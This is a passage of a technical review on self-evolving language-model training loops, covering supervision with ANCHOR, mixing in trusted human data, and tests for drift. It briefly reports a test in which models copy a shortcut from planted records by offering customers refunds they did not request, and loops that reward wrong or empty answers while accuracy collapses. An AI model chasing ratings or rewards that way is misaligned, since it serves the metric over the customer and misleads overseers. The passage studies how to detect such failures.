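|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.2 | 19.2% | 25 |
| R-Zero | 44.7 | 12.8% | 14 |
| R-Zero with fixed safety instructions | 44.8 | 11.2% | 18 |
| R-Zero with ANCHOR | 44.9 | 7.9% | 30 |

The 41 cases test whether a model copies bad habits from past records. In one, the records show that customers gave top ratings whenever the agent issued a refund, and a new customer then asks how to buy a pair of shoes. The model fails if it offers a refund the customer didn't request. The rise from 14 to 30 is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of cases. However, the test concerns shortcuts suggested by planted records, not errors in self-generated training data. For the four models trained with Absolute Zero, ANCHOR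 gained between zero and four cases.

Shi and colleagues report that supervision adds moderate overhead. A training step for the 8B model took 19.3 minutes instead of 17.4, but the supervisor also occupied four of the server's eight GPUs, so the time per step understates the extra compute. They found that reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit. The supervisor comes from the same model family as the R-Zero models it supervised, so it may share some of their mistakes.

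### Small amounts of human data

Another option is to mix a few trusted examples into each round. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the R-Few method, which Shi and colleagues cite as evidence that limited outside guidance can stabilise a self-evolving model. R-Quest's solver similarly gets a tenth of its training data from questions with trusted answers.

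A simple calculation shows how much a small share can correct. Suppose all problems turn on the same two possible readings, and the solver uses the right one with probability p. A fraction s of the problems have trusted labels, and a vote among nine answers labels the rest. Both groups have the same average influence on the weights, so the right reading gains ground if

s > (1 − s) × (chance that the vote is wrong − chance that it is right)

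| Solver's chance of the right reading, p | Chance that the vote is wrong | Trusted share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 62% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 45% |

A trusted share of 10% therefore corrects mistakes that are about as common as the right reading, but not one that the solver makes 70% of the time. It also wouldn't correct a mistake that the trusted problems don't cover. Trusted examples are likely to work better if people choose them to target known errors. They can also give the proposer good examples to imitate.

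Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with OPT-Zero, drawing 30% of the solver's problems in each round from an existing collection. The score rose from 90.3% to 91.3%, or about 15 more problems out of 1,492. The small gain is unsurprising, since Gurobi already supplied exact answers to the proposer's equations.

### Cost, coverage and independence

| Outside evidence | Main cost | What it covers | What still depends on a model |
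|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in SPICE | Collecting suitable text | Any subject with good texts | Reading the text and writing the question |
| True solutions in the puzzle study by Qi and colleagues | Solving or constructing each problem | Only the labelled problems | Nothing in the label |
| Rule engines in CoEvo | 28 to 62 hours of expert work per field | Steps covered by written rules | Choosing which valid cases to pose |
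| Gurobi in OPT-Zero | A licence and computing time | Linear planning problems | Matching the story to the equations |
| Supervisor in ANCHOR | Running a second, larger model | Almost any text | Every judgement it makes |

The sources with the broadest coverage depend most on a model's judgement. Combining sources could help if their errors differ. In OPT-Zero, for example, Gurobi could keep supplying the answers while an outside model checked for stories that don't match their equations. Comments like ANCHOR's wouldn't be enough, because a mismatched problem would still earn rewards, so the outside model would have to be able to remove it.

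### A practical test for drift

Developers can check whether a loop is drifting by setting aside a test before training and running it after every round. The test's answers must come from outside the loop, and using its scores to choose settings or the best round would gradually make it less independent. Comparing the scores with the solver's average reward inside the loop narrows down the possible explanations.

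| Reward inside the loop | Outside test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The solver is learning |
| Falls | Rises | The tasks are getting harder |
| Rises | Falls | The loop is rewarding wrong or empty answers |
| Stays level | Falls | The proposer is keeping success near its target with invalid or repetitive tasks |

The test has to be large enough to show a change. Near a score of 50%, the standard error is about 2 points with 600 questions and 9 points with 30.

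Shafayat and colleagues made this comparison and found that rewards stayed high while accuracy collapsed. CoEvo followed 600 fixed cases over eight rounds. The model trained without the rule engine peaked in the third round, and the share of its steps that broke a rule then rose from 4.1% to 47.3%. Qi and colleagues retested their models after each round, and Shi and colleagues retested one pair of models at intervals.

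The second part is to have people or an outside model inspect about 200 new tasks from each round and record whether each task is valid, whether its label is right and what type of problem it is. If many tasks are invalid, the proposer is the likely source. If the tasks are valid but the labels are wrong, the problem is in the scoring. Li, Huang and colleagues' study of R-Zero and R-Quest did this most completely, tracking validity, question types and test scores. CoEvo measured the variety of the model's outputs, which fell from 0.72 to 0.26 in the declining model. OPT-Zero tracked how often the proposer's code gave the same answer as its equations, but this check misses tasks whose story matches neither the code nor the equations.

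The last part is to freeze one component at a time. Suppose the score on the outside test peaks in round three and falls by round six. Developers can restart from the saved round-three models and repeat the next three rounds twice, once with the proposer frozen and once with the scorer frozen. If the decline disappears only when the proposer is frozen, the new tasks are the likely cause, and if it disappears only when the scorer is frozen, the likely cause is a change in the scoring. If the decline continues in both runs, the frozen components may already have been faulty in round three, or the solver may be losing variety on its own. When the roles share weights, the frozen role needs its own saved copy.

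A frozen proposer can also hold the solver back because its tasks become too easy, so the runs should be compared on whether the decline stops, not on which scores highest. Several studies froze a component or left it untrained, such as the proposer in CoEvo, OPT-Zero and R-Zero, the simulator in GenEnv and the judge in J-Zero. They were measuring how much it helped to train that component, so their results don't show what causes a decline.

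None of these steps can reveal an error that the outside test shares with the loop. CoEvo's 600 test cases came from the same rules that set its rewards, so a wrong rule would have raised both the rewards and the test score. The separate medical database was a better check because its builders hadn't used those rules.
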